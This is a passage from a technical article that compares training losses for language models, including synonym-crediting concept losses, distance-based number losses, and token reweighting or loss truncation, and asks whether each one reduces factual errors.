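The method then converts words into concepts. Zheng and Shani merged overlapping lists into a fixed set of 9,061 concepts, one of which contains "safety", "protection" and "security". Each word's probability is divided equally among its concepts. "Safety" has a probability of 32.1 percent and belongs to nine concepts, so it contributes 3.57 percentage points to this one. "Protection" belongs to 22 and contributes 1.46 points. Other members add small amounts, which brings the concept's probability to 5.23 percent.

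Its target is 68.7 percent: the whole share of "safety" and a little over half the shares of "protection" and "prevention". The rest of the target goes to other concepts that contain the three replacements. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between the target $q$ and the model's probabilities $p$, summed over concepts $c$:

$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\sum_c q(c)\log p(c)$$

Training minimizes this together with the ordinary loss and a third term that keeps the model close to its starting point everywhere else:

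$$L=L_{\text{ordinary}}+0.6\,L_{\text{concept}}+0.5\,L_{\text{retention}}$$

Even with the factor of 0.6, concept targets get a large weight, because each term is an average over its own positions. A typical training step for Llama has about 3,900 positions, and only six of them have a concept target, so a concept target counts about 400 times as much as the ordinary prediction at any one position. In the "safety" example, about half of that credit goes to "safety" itself. *Conceptizer* therefore both credits synonyms and puts a very large weight on a few hundred thousand chosen words.

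Some words also get credit unintentionally. The judging model rejected "security" in this sentence, but the scores of "security", "fortress" and "bunker" all rise because they belong to the same concept. These effects are tiny, since the model gives those words almost no probability. A stranger problem involves tokens that begin longer words. "Care" is the first token of "carelessness", so it belongs to a concept that also contains "error" and "mistake". When "mistake" appears in a text, training can therefore reward "care", which on its own means nearly the opposite of "carelessness".

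After 50,000 steps, Llama 1B assigned "protection" a probability of 42.1 percent at this position, against 38.6 percent after ordinary further training, and "safety" 25.5 percent, against 34.0. The total for the four credited words was 71.4 percent, lower than the 75.8 percent after ordinary training. The total rose from 67.4 to 75.7 percent in the smallest Qwen model and fell from 76.6 to 47.4 percent in the smallest Falcon model. One position in the training text proves little, but it is odd that the total probability of the intended meaning fell in two of three models in the paper's own example.

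The average over new text looks better, with the synonyms' typical probability 2.2 to 3.1 times as high as after ordinary further training, and higher in all nine models.

### Science questions and two controls

Zheng and Shani tested nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They ran every form of training from three random starting points. They compared *Conceptizer* with the original model, ordinary further training on the same text, and a version that used random synonyms.

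*Conceptizer* beat ordinary further training on four sets of multiple-choice science questions in all nine models, by 0.54 to 1.90 percentage points. The improvement was clear in all but Llama 8B, where the three runs varied too much. It also did better at classifying sentiment. Results on commonsense questions showed no clear change, with *Conceptizer*, ordinary training and the original model each scoring highest for three of the nine models.

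The method made the models somewhat worse at predicting text in general. For Llama 1B, perplexity over all tokens was 19.31, against 17.85 for ordinary further training, so the typical probability of the observed token was about 8 percent lower. Only about one in 1,900 test positions had a concept target, so nearly all of this decline was in the rest of the text, which includes the names and numbers.

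The random-synonym control gives each word the replacements of some other word, to test whether any variation in the target helps as much as real synonyms do. Averaged over the nine models, *Conceptizer* gained 1.2 points on science questions over ordinary training, while random synonyms gained 0.2. This is good evidence that credit for related words is better than credit for unrelated ones, but weaker evidence that credit for synonyms helps, because rewarding unrelated words may do harm. The control also sends the observed word's own credit to one of its concepts at random, and the observed word ended up with a lower probability than under *Conceptizer*.

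The more informative control keeps the 400-fold weight but puts all of it on the observed word, giving synonyms no credit. Zheng and Shani ran this control once on the smallest model of each family, so the table uses the matching single run for every method.

| | Ordinary training | Random synonyms | Extra weight on observed word | *Conceptizer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Llama 1B | 58.01% | 58.62% | 59.45% | 59.22% |
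| Science questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.01% | 64.48% | 64.76% | 65.36% |
| Science questions, Falcon3 1B | 62.26% | 62.81% | 64.39% | 63.95% |
| Typical probability of synonyms, Llama 1B | 0.216% | 0.313% | 0.298% | 0.464% |
| Perplexity on all text, Llama 1B | 17.85 | 19.88 | 19.66 | 19.31 |

On average, the extra weight raised scores on science questions by 1.44 points over ordinary training, and *Conceptizer* raised them by 1.42. The weighted model did better in two families and worse in one. Results for sentiment and commonsense were also close. The simplest explanation is that the models benefited from training concentrated on certain common nouns, verbs and adjectives, and that sharing the credit with synonyms made little difference.

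One run on each of three small models can't rule out a benefit from meaning, and the Qwen result is compatible with one. But showing that meaning drives the gain would require running this control several times on each of the nine models. *Conceptizer* does give synonyms a higher probability than the weighted version does, and it raises perplexity less. However, its training directly rewards something close to what the synonym test measures, and the judging model that built the training lists also chose the test synonyms.

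Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control and reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared their pooled loss with ordinary training that gave nouns, verbs and adjectives a weight of 5. The weighted models predicted the observed words better, but the concept models agreed more closely with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. This supports a role for meaning in how a model represents sentences. The concept models also did better on science questions than models trained ordinarily or with random synonyms, but Zhang and colleagues reported comparisons with the weighted models only for sentence similarity and perplexity.

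The similarity gain over other methods also nearly vanished when Zhang and colleagues trained their models further on pairs of matching and contradictory sentences. Versions of the same model had differed by as much as 30 points before this training, but afterward they were within 1.2 points of one another, including those that had learned from random synonyms.

### Words without synonyms

Concept targets apply to only 0.15 to 0.24 percent of positions in *Conceptizer*, partly for practical reasons. Zheng and Shani collected only about 3 percent of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the training text for Llama. They had to exclude three quarters of those because the method cannot yet handle words that Llama's tokenizer splits into several tokens. More computing and a longer word list could fix this.

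More data would not help with words that have no synonym. Of the 2.33 million word occurrences that the judging model reviewed, about 490,000 were left with no replacement. *Conceptizer* describes these as mostly names, codes and specialized terms such as "insulin". The collection had already excluded most proper nouns, because it covered only common nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Factual errors often involve words that have no synonyms. No other word can replace the name of a drug, a patient's identifier or an aircraft's callsign. "Left" has no real synonym in a report about an artery, and many of the hallucinations in the thrombectomy summaries confused it with "right". When the list contains only one word, the pooled loss is $-\log p$ of that word, which is the standard loss. Numbers also lack synonyms, but a wrong number can be close to the right one, so its credit could depend on the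 distance between them.

None of the three concept papers measured false statements in text that a model wrote. Iyer and colleagues tested classification and listed hallucination among the risks they had not explored. Zhang and colleagues did not test free generation and gave the same warning. *Conceptizer* scored its science questions by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so the models generated no text. Its gain of about a point means that a model more often ranked the true answer above the false ones, which is a factual improvement of a kind. But the score treats all wrong answers alike and does not measure what the model would write unprompted.

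A first test of reversals would not require generated text. *Conceptizer* already adds up the probability of each word's synonyms on new text, and the same program could do this for antonyms. The two totals could well rise together, because a model that has learned to predict a verb about changing a dose may give more probability to both "lowered" and "increased".

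## Penalizing numbers by how far off they are

A number has no synonyms, but some wrong values are closer to it than others. If a patient's temperature is 38.4 degrees, reporting 38.3 will rarely matter, while reporting 33.4 would suggest hypothermia. Cross-entropy does not reflect this difference. When the next digit should be 4, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on 3 or on 9.

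Several groups have therefore added a term to the training objective that grows with the distance between the correct number and the predicted one. This term penalizes errors by their consequences, but unlike the penalties for words, it doesn't have to be specified by hand for every pair because it can be calculated by subtraction.

### Two forms of Number Token Loss

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, proposed two versions of this term under the name Number Token Loss. Let $y$ be the right digit, $v_j$ the numerical value of token $j$, and $p_j$ the model's probability for that token. The first version takes the probability-weighted average of the digits and squares its distance from the right one:

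$$L_{\text{squared}}=\Big(y-\sum_j p_j v_j\Big)^2$$

In *Better autoregressive regression with LLMs via regression-aware fine-tuning* (2025), Lukasik, Meng and colleagues independently developed the same idea for tasks where the whole answer is a number.

The squared form is flawed because the loss can be zero even when the model will always write a wrong digit. If the answer is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5, the average is 4, so the loss is zero. The same happens if it puts half on 0 and half on 8.

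The second version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share of the probability costs that share times the distance it travels. Here all the probability has to end up on the right digit, so the formula is simple:

$$L_{\text{Wasserstein}}=\sum_j p_j\,|y-v_j|$$

Errors on opposite sides of the answer no longer cancel. If the answer is 4, a model that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5 now has a loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and only a model that is certain of 4 has a loss of zero. The table compares the losses for this example.

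| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on 4, 0.6 on 5 | 0.916 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 on 4, 0.6 on 9 | 0.916 | 9.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 on 4, 0.3 on 3, 0.3 on 5 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 on 4, 0.3 on 0, 0.3 on 8 | 0.916 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 on 3, 0.5 on 5 | infinite | 0 | 1.0 |

Zausinger and colleagues multiplied the new term by 0.3 and added it to cross-entropy, which on its own rules out the last row.

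Adding the Wasserstein term changes what a perfect model would predict when the answer is uncertain. Suppose that in some context the number is 3 in 30 percent of the texts, 5 in 30 percent and 9 in 40 percent. With the Wasserstein term alone, the model would put all its probability on 5, the median, because 5 is off by 2.2 on average, while 9, the most common number, is off by 3.0. When the term is added with a factor of 0.3, the best probabilities are about 28 percent for 3, 35 percent for 5 and 37 percent for 9. This is a mild shift toward the middle, and whether it is desirable depends on what the number is for.

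Both forms improved accuracy in experiments. Zausinger and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, on 25 million mathematics questions. It answered 64 percent of new questions correctly with cross-entropy, 72 percent with the squared form and 75 percent with the Wasserstein form. On questions harder than those in training, the Wasserstein form raised accuracy from 36.7 to 43.2 percent. A version with 3 billion parameters improved from 13.5 to 17.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The gains were uneven. In a multiplication test, the error of a mid-sized GPT-2 model fell only from 0.43 to 0.42, while a small IBM model's error on longer numbers fell from 0.68 to 0.23.

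### From digits to whole numbers

Number Token Loss scores digits separately and weights them equally. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a target of 0.98. An answer of 1.01 is off by 0.03, and an answer of 1.98 is off by 1.00. But adding up the differences between digits gives an error of 1 + 9 + 7 = 17 for 1.01 and only 1 for 1.98.

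Their remedy, Numerical Token Integrity Loss, adds a weight for each digit's place and two terms for the whole number. If $X$ is the model's number, $Y$ the right one, $n$ the number of digits and $W_k$ the Wasserstein loss on digit $k$, counted from the left starting at 0, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1+\sigma)^{\,n-k-1}\,W_k+\alpha\,\frac{|X-Y|}{\max(X,Y)}+\beta\,\log\frac{\max(X,Y)}{\min(X,Y)}$$

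Fei and colleagues set $\sigma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.2. The digits of a three-digit number then get weights of 1.44, 1.2 and 1, although their place values differ by factors of ten. Using real place values would not solve the problem. If the correct number is 0.98, adding up the digit errors in hundredths would give 100 + 90 + 7 = 197 for 1.01 but only 100 for 1.98, because going from 0.98 to 1.01 changes every digit.

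The whole-number terms rank the two answers correctly, with a relative error of 0.03 for 1.01 and 0.51 for 1.98. But these terms are multiplied by 0.2, which makes them too small to correct the ranking in the total loss. The total is about 19 for 1.01, the better answer, and less than 2 for 1.98.

Teacher forcing can also make the loss score a number the model would never have written. Suppose a model would write 1.01 on its own but continues with "98" when training supplies the correct beginning, "0." The loss then combines the model's first digit with its later ones and scores 1.98.

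The method still improved results, most clearly on reading clocks. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned four models that accept images, and all four read more clock faces correctly with the method than with cross-entropy. The 6-billion-parameter Yi-VL improved the most, with its accuracy rising from 76.2 to 87.4 percent and its average error falling from 57 to 27 minutes. With a plain Wasserstein loss, the same model reached only 75.1 percent accuracy, with an average error of 55 minutes. Gains on GSM8K were smaller, between 0.8 and 3.2 points across four text models.

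Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of assembled numbers, because the model writes the complete number $\hat{y}$ before a program scores it. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the reward $-(\hat{y}-y)^2$, after rescaling the numbers. They started with small networks already trained with cross-entropy to predict one number, such as the demand for rental bikes, from a table of data, and tested them on 100 such tasks.

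For each prediction, the network generated 128 numbers, and the researchers used either their median or their mean. The table gives the root mean square error (lower is better).

| Training | Median of 128 | Mean of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.548 | 0.533 |
| Then Number Token Loss (Wasserstein) | 0.548 | 0.531 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 0.519 | 0.515 |

Reinforcement learning clearly did best. But taking the mean instead of the median reduced the first network's error far more than Number Token Loss did, with no further training. The mean is the right choice when the cost is squared error, so this is a small example of Elkan's approach, which applies costs after training.

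The cross-entropy network also did slightly better than a network trained directly on squared error, which scored 0.556. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) had argued that cross-entropy is a valid way to train digit-by-digit prediction. Given enough examples, a model can learn from the data alone that 3 and 5 are likely when 4 is. The argument applies to models that write one digit per token and can only choose valid digits, and not every language model works this way.

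In a second test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model that predicts how long a program will take to run. This model writes numbers in scientific notation, where one wrong digit in the exponent can change the result by a factor of ten or more. Its typical error started at 1.095 and rose to 16.4 after more training with cross-entropy and to 24.0 with Number Token Loss. With reinforcement learning, the error was almost unchanged at 1.094. This was no better than always guessing the average, although the model did become better at ranking programs by speed.

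Reinforcement learning also made the predictions less varied. The entropy of the networks' output on the table tasks fell by more than half. When given many attempts, the original network was more likely than the one trained with reinforcement learning to produce at least one number close to the truth. Chen and colleagues warn that the lost variety harms estimates of uncertainty. A user who wants to know whether a dangerous value is possible would learn less from sampling several answers.

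### How much of the gain comes from distance

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, took the opposite approach and removed distance from the loss. Their Digit Entropy Loss adds this term to cross-entropy at each digit:

$$u\sum_k p_k B_k$$

$p_k$ is the probability of digit $k$ among the ten digits. The model's raw score for digit $k$ also gives a separate yes-or-no probability $s_k$ that the digit is right. $B_k$ is $-\log s_k$ for the right digit and $-\log(1-s_k)$, an unlikelihood loss, for each wrong one. If 3 and 9 are both wrong and have equal probabilities, they again get the same penalty. The place weight $u$ is 1 for units, 3 for tens, 5 for hundreds, and slightly below 1 for decimals.

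Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Digit Entropy Loss beat cross-entropy by 1.7 to 3.8 points and Number Token Loss by 0.9 to 1.8. When they put the distance back into their loss, without place weights, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.1 to 54.3 percent. They suggest that distance conflicts with what models learn from text, where digits often serve as symbols. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the internal vector for 0 is closer to the vector for 8 than to the vector for 1.

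In answers to GSM8K problems, Number Token Loss reduced the average digit error in every place, units through ten thousands. But the error of the complete numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.72 with cross-entropy to 0.78. Digit Entropy Loss, which does not use distance, reduced it to 0.63.

Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, kept distance but changed how the penalty grows. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Let $r_i$ be the model's probability for digit $i$ minus the target, and let the similarity of two digits be $K_{ij}=e^{-(v_i-v_j)^2/8}$. The loss adds two terms to cross-entropy, with a joint factor of 3:

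$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,r_i r_j+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,(r_i-r_j)^2$$

The first term, the alignment term, can never exceed 2. When the answer is 4 and the model is certain of a wrong digit, this term is 0.24 for a 3 and 1.91 for a 9. The second, the smoothness term, discourages sharp differences between the errors on neighboring digits. But with the published settings, it penalizes the near miss more, at 1.13 for a 3 and 0.71 for a 9.

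Zuo and colleagues tested whether distance matters by shuffling the digits' values, so that 4 might count as close to 9 and far from 5. The table shows the percentage of exact answers. The first two rows are for a text model with 1.5 billion parameters and the last two for an image model with 3 billion.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Alignment, shuffled values | Alignment, true values | Smoothness only | Both terms |
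|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.97 | 56.17 | 57.16 | 56.48 | 57.77 |
| Arithmetic | 51.83 | 51.98 | 52.37 | 53.84 | 53.83 |
| Clock faces | 46.39 | 67.98 | 68.61 | 75.14 | 74.30 |
| Charts | 71.44 | 71.74 | 71.95 | 71.95 | 72.21 |

True values beat shuffled values every time, which Zuo and colleagues take as evidence that the loss has to reflect real distance. But on clock faces, shuffled values produced 97 percent of the gain, and the remaining difference is nine pictures out of 1,440. The smoothness term, which penalizes near misses more heavily, did even better. On GSM8K, shuffled values produced just over half of the gain from alignment.

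As with *Conceptizer*, much of the improvement probably comes from putting extra weight on certain tokens, in this case digits. Zuo and colleagues did not include the obvious control, ordinary cross-entropy with a larger position weight on digits.

The later comparisons confirm only some of the gains from Number Token Loss. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

| Test and model | Cross-entropy | Number Token Loss | Newer loss |
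|---|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.8 | 53.8 | 55.4 (Digit Entropy Loss) |
| Seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3 | 68.8 | 70.6 (Digit Entropy Loss) |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.8 (smooth MMD) |
| GSM8K, SmolLM3 3B | 67.8 | 64.1 | 70.7 (smooth MMD) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 55.7 | 48.1 | 57.7 (smooth MMD) |

The two worse results on GSM8K probably have a technical cause. SmolLM3 and Llama 3 have a token for every number from 0 to 999, so a wrong token can be off by as much as 999, compared with at most 9 for single-digit tokens. Zausinger and colleagues had warned about this and recommended single-digit tokens. Zuo and colleagues also multiplied Number Token Loss by 2 instead of the original 0.3, and they chose 2 by testing on two models with single-digit tokens.

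The average errors on arithmetic are harder to explain away, because a loss designed to bring wrong numbers closer to the correct ones should improve this measure more than any other. Number Token Loss led to a larger average error than cross-entropy in all four text models, including the two that got more answers exactly right with it. Numerical Token Integrity Loss led to a larger average error in three of the four.

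*HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behavior, reports more encouraging results. Both models tested predicted numbers and probabilities better with Number Token Loss than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### When distance tracks harm

The most direct evidence on large errors comes from Zuo and colleagues, who sorted the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems by size of error. With smooth MMD, exact answers rose from 726 to 762. Answers that were off by half or more fell from 331 to 283, or from 56 to 51 percent of all wrong answers, and answers ten times too large fell from nine to four. If these answers had been measurements in a report, smooth MMD would probably have prevented some harm.

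For measurements, distance from the correct value is a sensible penalty, but someone has to choose the scale. An error of 10 milligrams is serious when the dose is 5 milligrams and trivial when it is 500, so relative error is often better than absolute error.

For telephone numbers, patient identifiers and product codes, how far off a wrong number is doesn't matter. Calling a telephone number that is off by one reaches the wrong person, as any other wrong number would. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Zheng and colleagues mention dates, addresses and serial numbers as cases where digits serve as symbols.

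Penalizing distance could even distort what a model writes in these cases. If all ten digits are equally likely, as they might be at the end of an unfamiliar telephone number, guesses of 4 and 5 are closest to the truth on average. With the factor of 0.3, the optimal model gives 4 and 5 a probability of 12.5 percent each, and 0 and 9 about 7 percent each. The model would use middle digits more often in the numbers it invents, without making them more useful.

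Thresholds are a more dangerous case because distance seems like an appropriate measure of error there. Suppose the right dose is 48 milligrams and anything above 50 is toxic. A dose of 38 is off by 10 and leaves the patient somewhat undertreated, while a dose of 52 is off by only 4 and could poison them. Altitudes can work the same way, since the next level up may be occupied while a more distant one is empty.

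Penalizing squared error can also teach a model to write a harmful compromise between two possible numbers. Suppose a recording is unclear and the doctor is equally likely to have said "fifteen" or "fifty". The expected penalty is lowest for 32.5, at about 306, compared with about 613 for either 15 or 50. The model would learn to write 32.5, a dose that is certainly wrong, when it should ask which number the doctor meant.

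Zausinger and colleagues point out that their Wasserstein formula accepts any table of penalties for confusing one number token with another, not only distances, so a designer could penalize some confusions 20 times as heavily as others. But such a table applies to single tokens, and whether a 5 in a dose is dangerous depends on the other digits, the drug and the patient.

A reward for the whole number is better suited to thresholds, because the scorer can compare 52 with the limit of 50 directly. In the test on running times, Chen and colleagues compressed extreme values and capped the penalty at 50, but they did this to keep outliers from dominating training. A penalty based on harm would need the safe limit for each drug and patient, which can't be worked out from the difference between the predicted and correct numbers.

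## Choosing which tokens and facts to learn from

In the experiments on synonyms and numbers, much of the improvement probably came from putting extra weight on certain tokens. Other methods change only how much each token or example counts and leave the target as it is. A program sets this weight, usually based on how well a model already predicts the token or example.

Some methods give more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly, because it has the most to learn from them. Others drop the examples it predicts worst, because those are the most likely to be wrong.

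### More weight for hard tokens

*MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that 135 words account for half of the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of English text, and raises the concern that models may neglect less common words. One remedy, focal loss, comes from image recognition. It multiplies the loss by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token, so well-predicted tokens count for little. But many sports can follow "I like playing", so "basketball" might get a probability of only 0.18, and therefore a large weight, without being hard to learn.

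Su and colleagues therefore base the weight on the entropy $H$ of the model's whole prediction:

$$L=-(1+H)^{\gamma}\log p(w),\qquad H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and $\log n$ when it divides its probability equally among $n$ words. With $\gamma=1$, the usual setting in the experiments, the formula reduces the problem with "basketball" but doesn't remove it. If ten sports are equally likely, the entropy is 2.3, so "basketball" still counts about three times as much as a word with a probability of 0.99. With focal loss, it would count 90 times as much.

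Su and colleagues' largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, answered trivia questions from memory. On TriviaQA, the new loss raised the share of correct answers from 17.1 to 20.6 percent when the prompt contained no examples, and from 26.3 to 28.8 percent when it contained five. On a second set, WebQuestions, the differences ranged from −0.2 to +0.4 points. The method may therefore help a model learn rare facts, although they report no repeated runs. They also warn that noisy text tends to produce high entropy, and the formula then gives extra weight to mistakes in the training data.

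In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tried to separate useful hard tokens from ones the model had little hope of learning. They first tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while training a small model on web pages about mathematics. The loss stayed low for 51 percent of the tokens, fell from high to low for 26 percent, stayed high for 11 percent and rose for 12 percent.

Their method uses a second model, the reference model, which they trained on high-quality text. The score of each token is its excess loss:

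$$L_{\text{excess}}=L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{reference}}$$

Only the 60 or 70 percent of tokens with the highest excess loss count in training. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the excess loss is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61, and the token probably counts. If both give it 0.01, the excess loss is 0, and the token probably doesn't count, even though the model's loss on it is 4.61.

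A model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 38.1 percent on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6 percent after ordinary training on the same web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2 percent, compared with 55.8 percent. The reference model had learned from half a billion tokens of selected mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, and the ordinary models had no access to this material, even indirectly. In a version without high-quality reference data, the gain was at most 3.3 points, so the extra data may explain a good part of the larger gains.

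How well excess loss selects facts depends on the text chosen to train the reference model. If a surname never appears in that text, the reference model gives it as low a probability as a typing error, so neither is selected for training. Lin and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and general benchmarks, but did not count false statements.

### Dropping examples that look wrong

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, took the opposite view of hard examples. They studied data used to train models to write headlines for news articles. In a sample of 300 headlines, 35 percent contained facts missing from the article. One article announced new software from Microsoft, and its headline added that the release was on Thursday. A model that learns to predict such unsupported days will invent days for other headlines.

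Headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, and the others 20.5. More than 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained an added fact. Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, uses this difference. Training starts normally on all the examples, because early losses are uninformative and the model can learn something about style even from a faulty headline. Then the program keeps track of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and ignores every new example whose loss is above a cutoff.

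The cutoff was set to drop 60 percent of the headlines. If the sample was representative, at least a quarter of all headlines were sound but dropped anyway.

Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. Headlines from the new method scored 3.79, those by journalists 3.63, and those from the ordinary model with beam search, a standard way of finding probable outputs, 3.51. But besides truncating the loss, Kang and Hashimoto generated many headlines and picked one from the tenth with the highest probability under the model. They did not have the workers rate either change on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training objective.

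*Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) applied truncation to individual tokens in the second half of training and also reported that the resulting summaries were more factual than those from ordinary training.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the idea on five other collections of summaries and simplified texts and found a much smaller difference in loss. Many medical summaries in the Cochrane collection state that the evidence "is current to" a date that the source never mentions, and models learn to write the phrase with a wrong date. Before fine-tuning, the loss on examples with unsupported content like this was no higher than on the others. After one pass through the data it was higher in all five collections, but the losses of the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

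Flores and Cohan then looked at the tokens in names, dates, numbers and medical conditions. In four collections, the unsupported tokens had a clearly higher loss than the supported ones, for example 1.59 against 0.33 in Cochrane. In XSum, a collection of BBC news summaries, the supported tokens had the higher loss, at 1.35 against 0.95. Perhaps journalists add details that a model can easily guess, such as a politician's first name. A loss cutoff based on these tokens would tend to remove supported details from XSum before unsupported ones.

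The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained at least one unsupported name, date, number or condition. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation on names and numbers | Unsupported sentences removed | Unsupported examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi (medical) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
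| ASSET (general) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

For the last two columns, a program checked each training summary against its source and removed either the unsupported sentences or the whole example. On both news collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, removing only the unsupported sentences worked better than using the loss to guess what to remove. Removing whole examples worked better than using the loss only on XSum.

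These are reductions in factual errors, which most of the work on synonyms and numbers did not measure. But the largest reduction, in Cochrane, came with a fall from 44.7 to 21.8 in ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the reference summary. A summary that mentions fewer dates and conditions has fewer chances to get one wrong, and the hallucination rate does not count omissions or contradictions. If the source says that a nurse reduced the dose and the summary says "increased", the source can still support every name and number in the summary.

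### A rare name and a misheard one

More recent methods have refined the weights without settling the disagreement. They usually combine the probability $p$ that the model gave the observed token with the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these methods. DFT uses $p$ as the weight, so a token that the model gave a low probability hardly counts. ProFit ignores every token whose probability falls below a threshold. EAFT uses the entropy of the model's top $K$ candidates, divided by $\log K$.

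Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, proposed a method called RankTuner, which uses ranks. If $R$ is the observed token's place in the model's list of candidates and $E[R]$ is the average place of a token drawn from the model's own distribution, the weight is

$$2^{\,f(E[R])-f(R)},\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}$$

The weight is above 1 when the token ranks lower than the model's own uncertainty would explain.

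The next table applies five of these rules to invented cases. In the first, the text has "reduced" and the model gave it a probability of 0.4, as models A and B did earlier. In the second, 100 surnames are equally likely and the text has the right one. In the third, the transcriber misheard and wrote another of the 100. In the last, the model gave 0.97 to "reduced", 0.02 to "lowered" and 0.01 to "increased", and the text has "increased". For EAFT, $K$ is 100.

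| Weight | "Reduced" | Correct surname | Misheard surname | Unexpected "increased" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MiLe Loss | 1.94 | 5.61 | 5.61 | 1.15 |
| DFT | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAFT | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| RankTuner | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

Every rule gives the correct surname and the misheard one the same weight because the formulas use only the model's probabilities, which the model computed before it received the name the writer used. For the same reason, no rule distinguishes model A, which gave a higher probability to "lowered", from model B, which gave a higher probability to "increased". Telling a rare fact from a mistake requires information from outside the model, such as the source document or a second account of the event.

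The rules differ most on the unexpected "increased", which is also the most consequential case. EAFT almost ignores it, because text that contradicts a model's confident prediction may be unreliable and learning from it could overwrite useful knowledge. RankTuner gives it extra weight, because it treats a confident prediction that missed the word as a critical mistake. Both approaches are reasonable, and RankTuner's is right if the nurse really did increase the dose, while EAFT's is right if the transcriber made an error.

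Yu and colleagues tested how well their rule, RankTuner, resists noise by inserting irrelevant tokens into training texts and measuring how many ended up among the 10 percent of tokens with the highest weights. Weights based on entropy put 55 percent of the inserted tokens in that group, weights based on probability put 40 percent, and RankTuner put 26 percent. RankTuner did clearly better than the other two, but random weights would have put only about 10 percent there.

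A drawback of DFT is that it pushes a model to always predict the most common word, because multiplying the loss by $p$ at each training step has the same effect as maximizing the average probability of the observed word. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of the texts say "increased", a perfect model trained this way would never write that word. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. The probabilities of tokens the model favored at the start moved toward one, and those of the tokens it had ranked lowest moved toward zero.

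Wang and colleagues therefore calculated each token's weight using a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples and tested it on medical questions. Weighting each token by its original probability gave an average accuracy of 35.8 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. But training only on the half of the tokens with the lowest original probability gave 35.7 percent. Because two nearly opposite rules beat ordinary training by almost the same amount, it is hard to believe either theory about which tokens matter. Wang and colleagues also warn that important terms in a specialized field may start with a low probability, so weighting by probability could suppress what the model most needs to learn.

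Researchers disagree about which tokens ordinary training emphasizes. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that easy tokens use up most of the training effort. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, say that a model learns most aggressively from the tokens it finds least likely. For a single token, Li and colleagues are right, since one training step raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. Easy tokens can matter as much only because there are so many of them. If 95 of 100 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the other 5 have a probability of 0.01, the two groups have about the same total effect (4.75 and 4.95).

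Li and colleagues prefer to fine-tune normally and then adjust how strongly each learned change applies, choosing the adjustment that makes the model's predictions most certain. Their analysis of a simple case with two possible answers shows that this helps when the model already favors the right answer but strengthens the error when it favors the wrong one.

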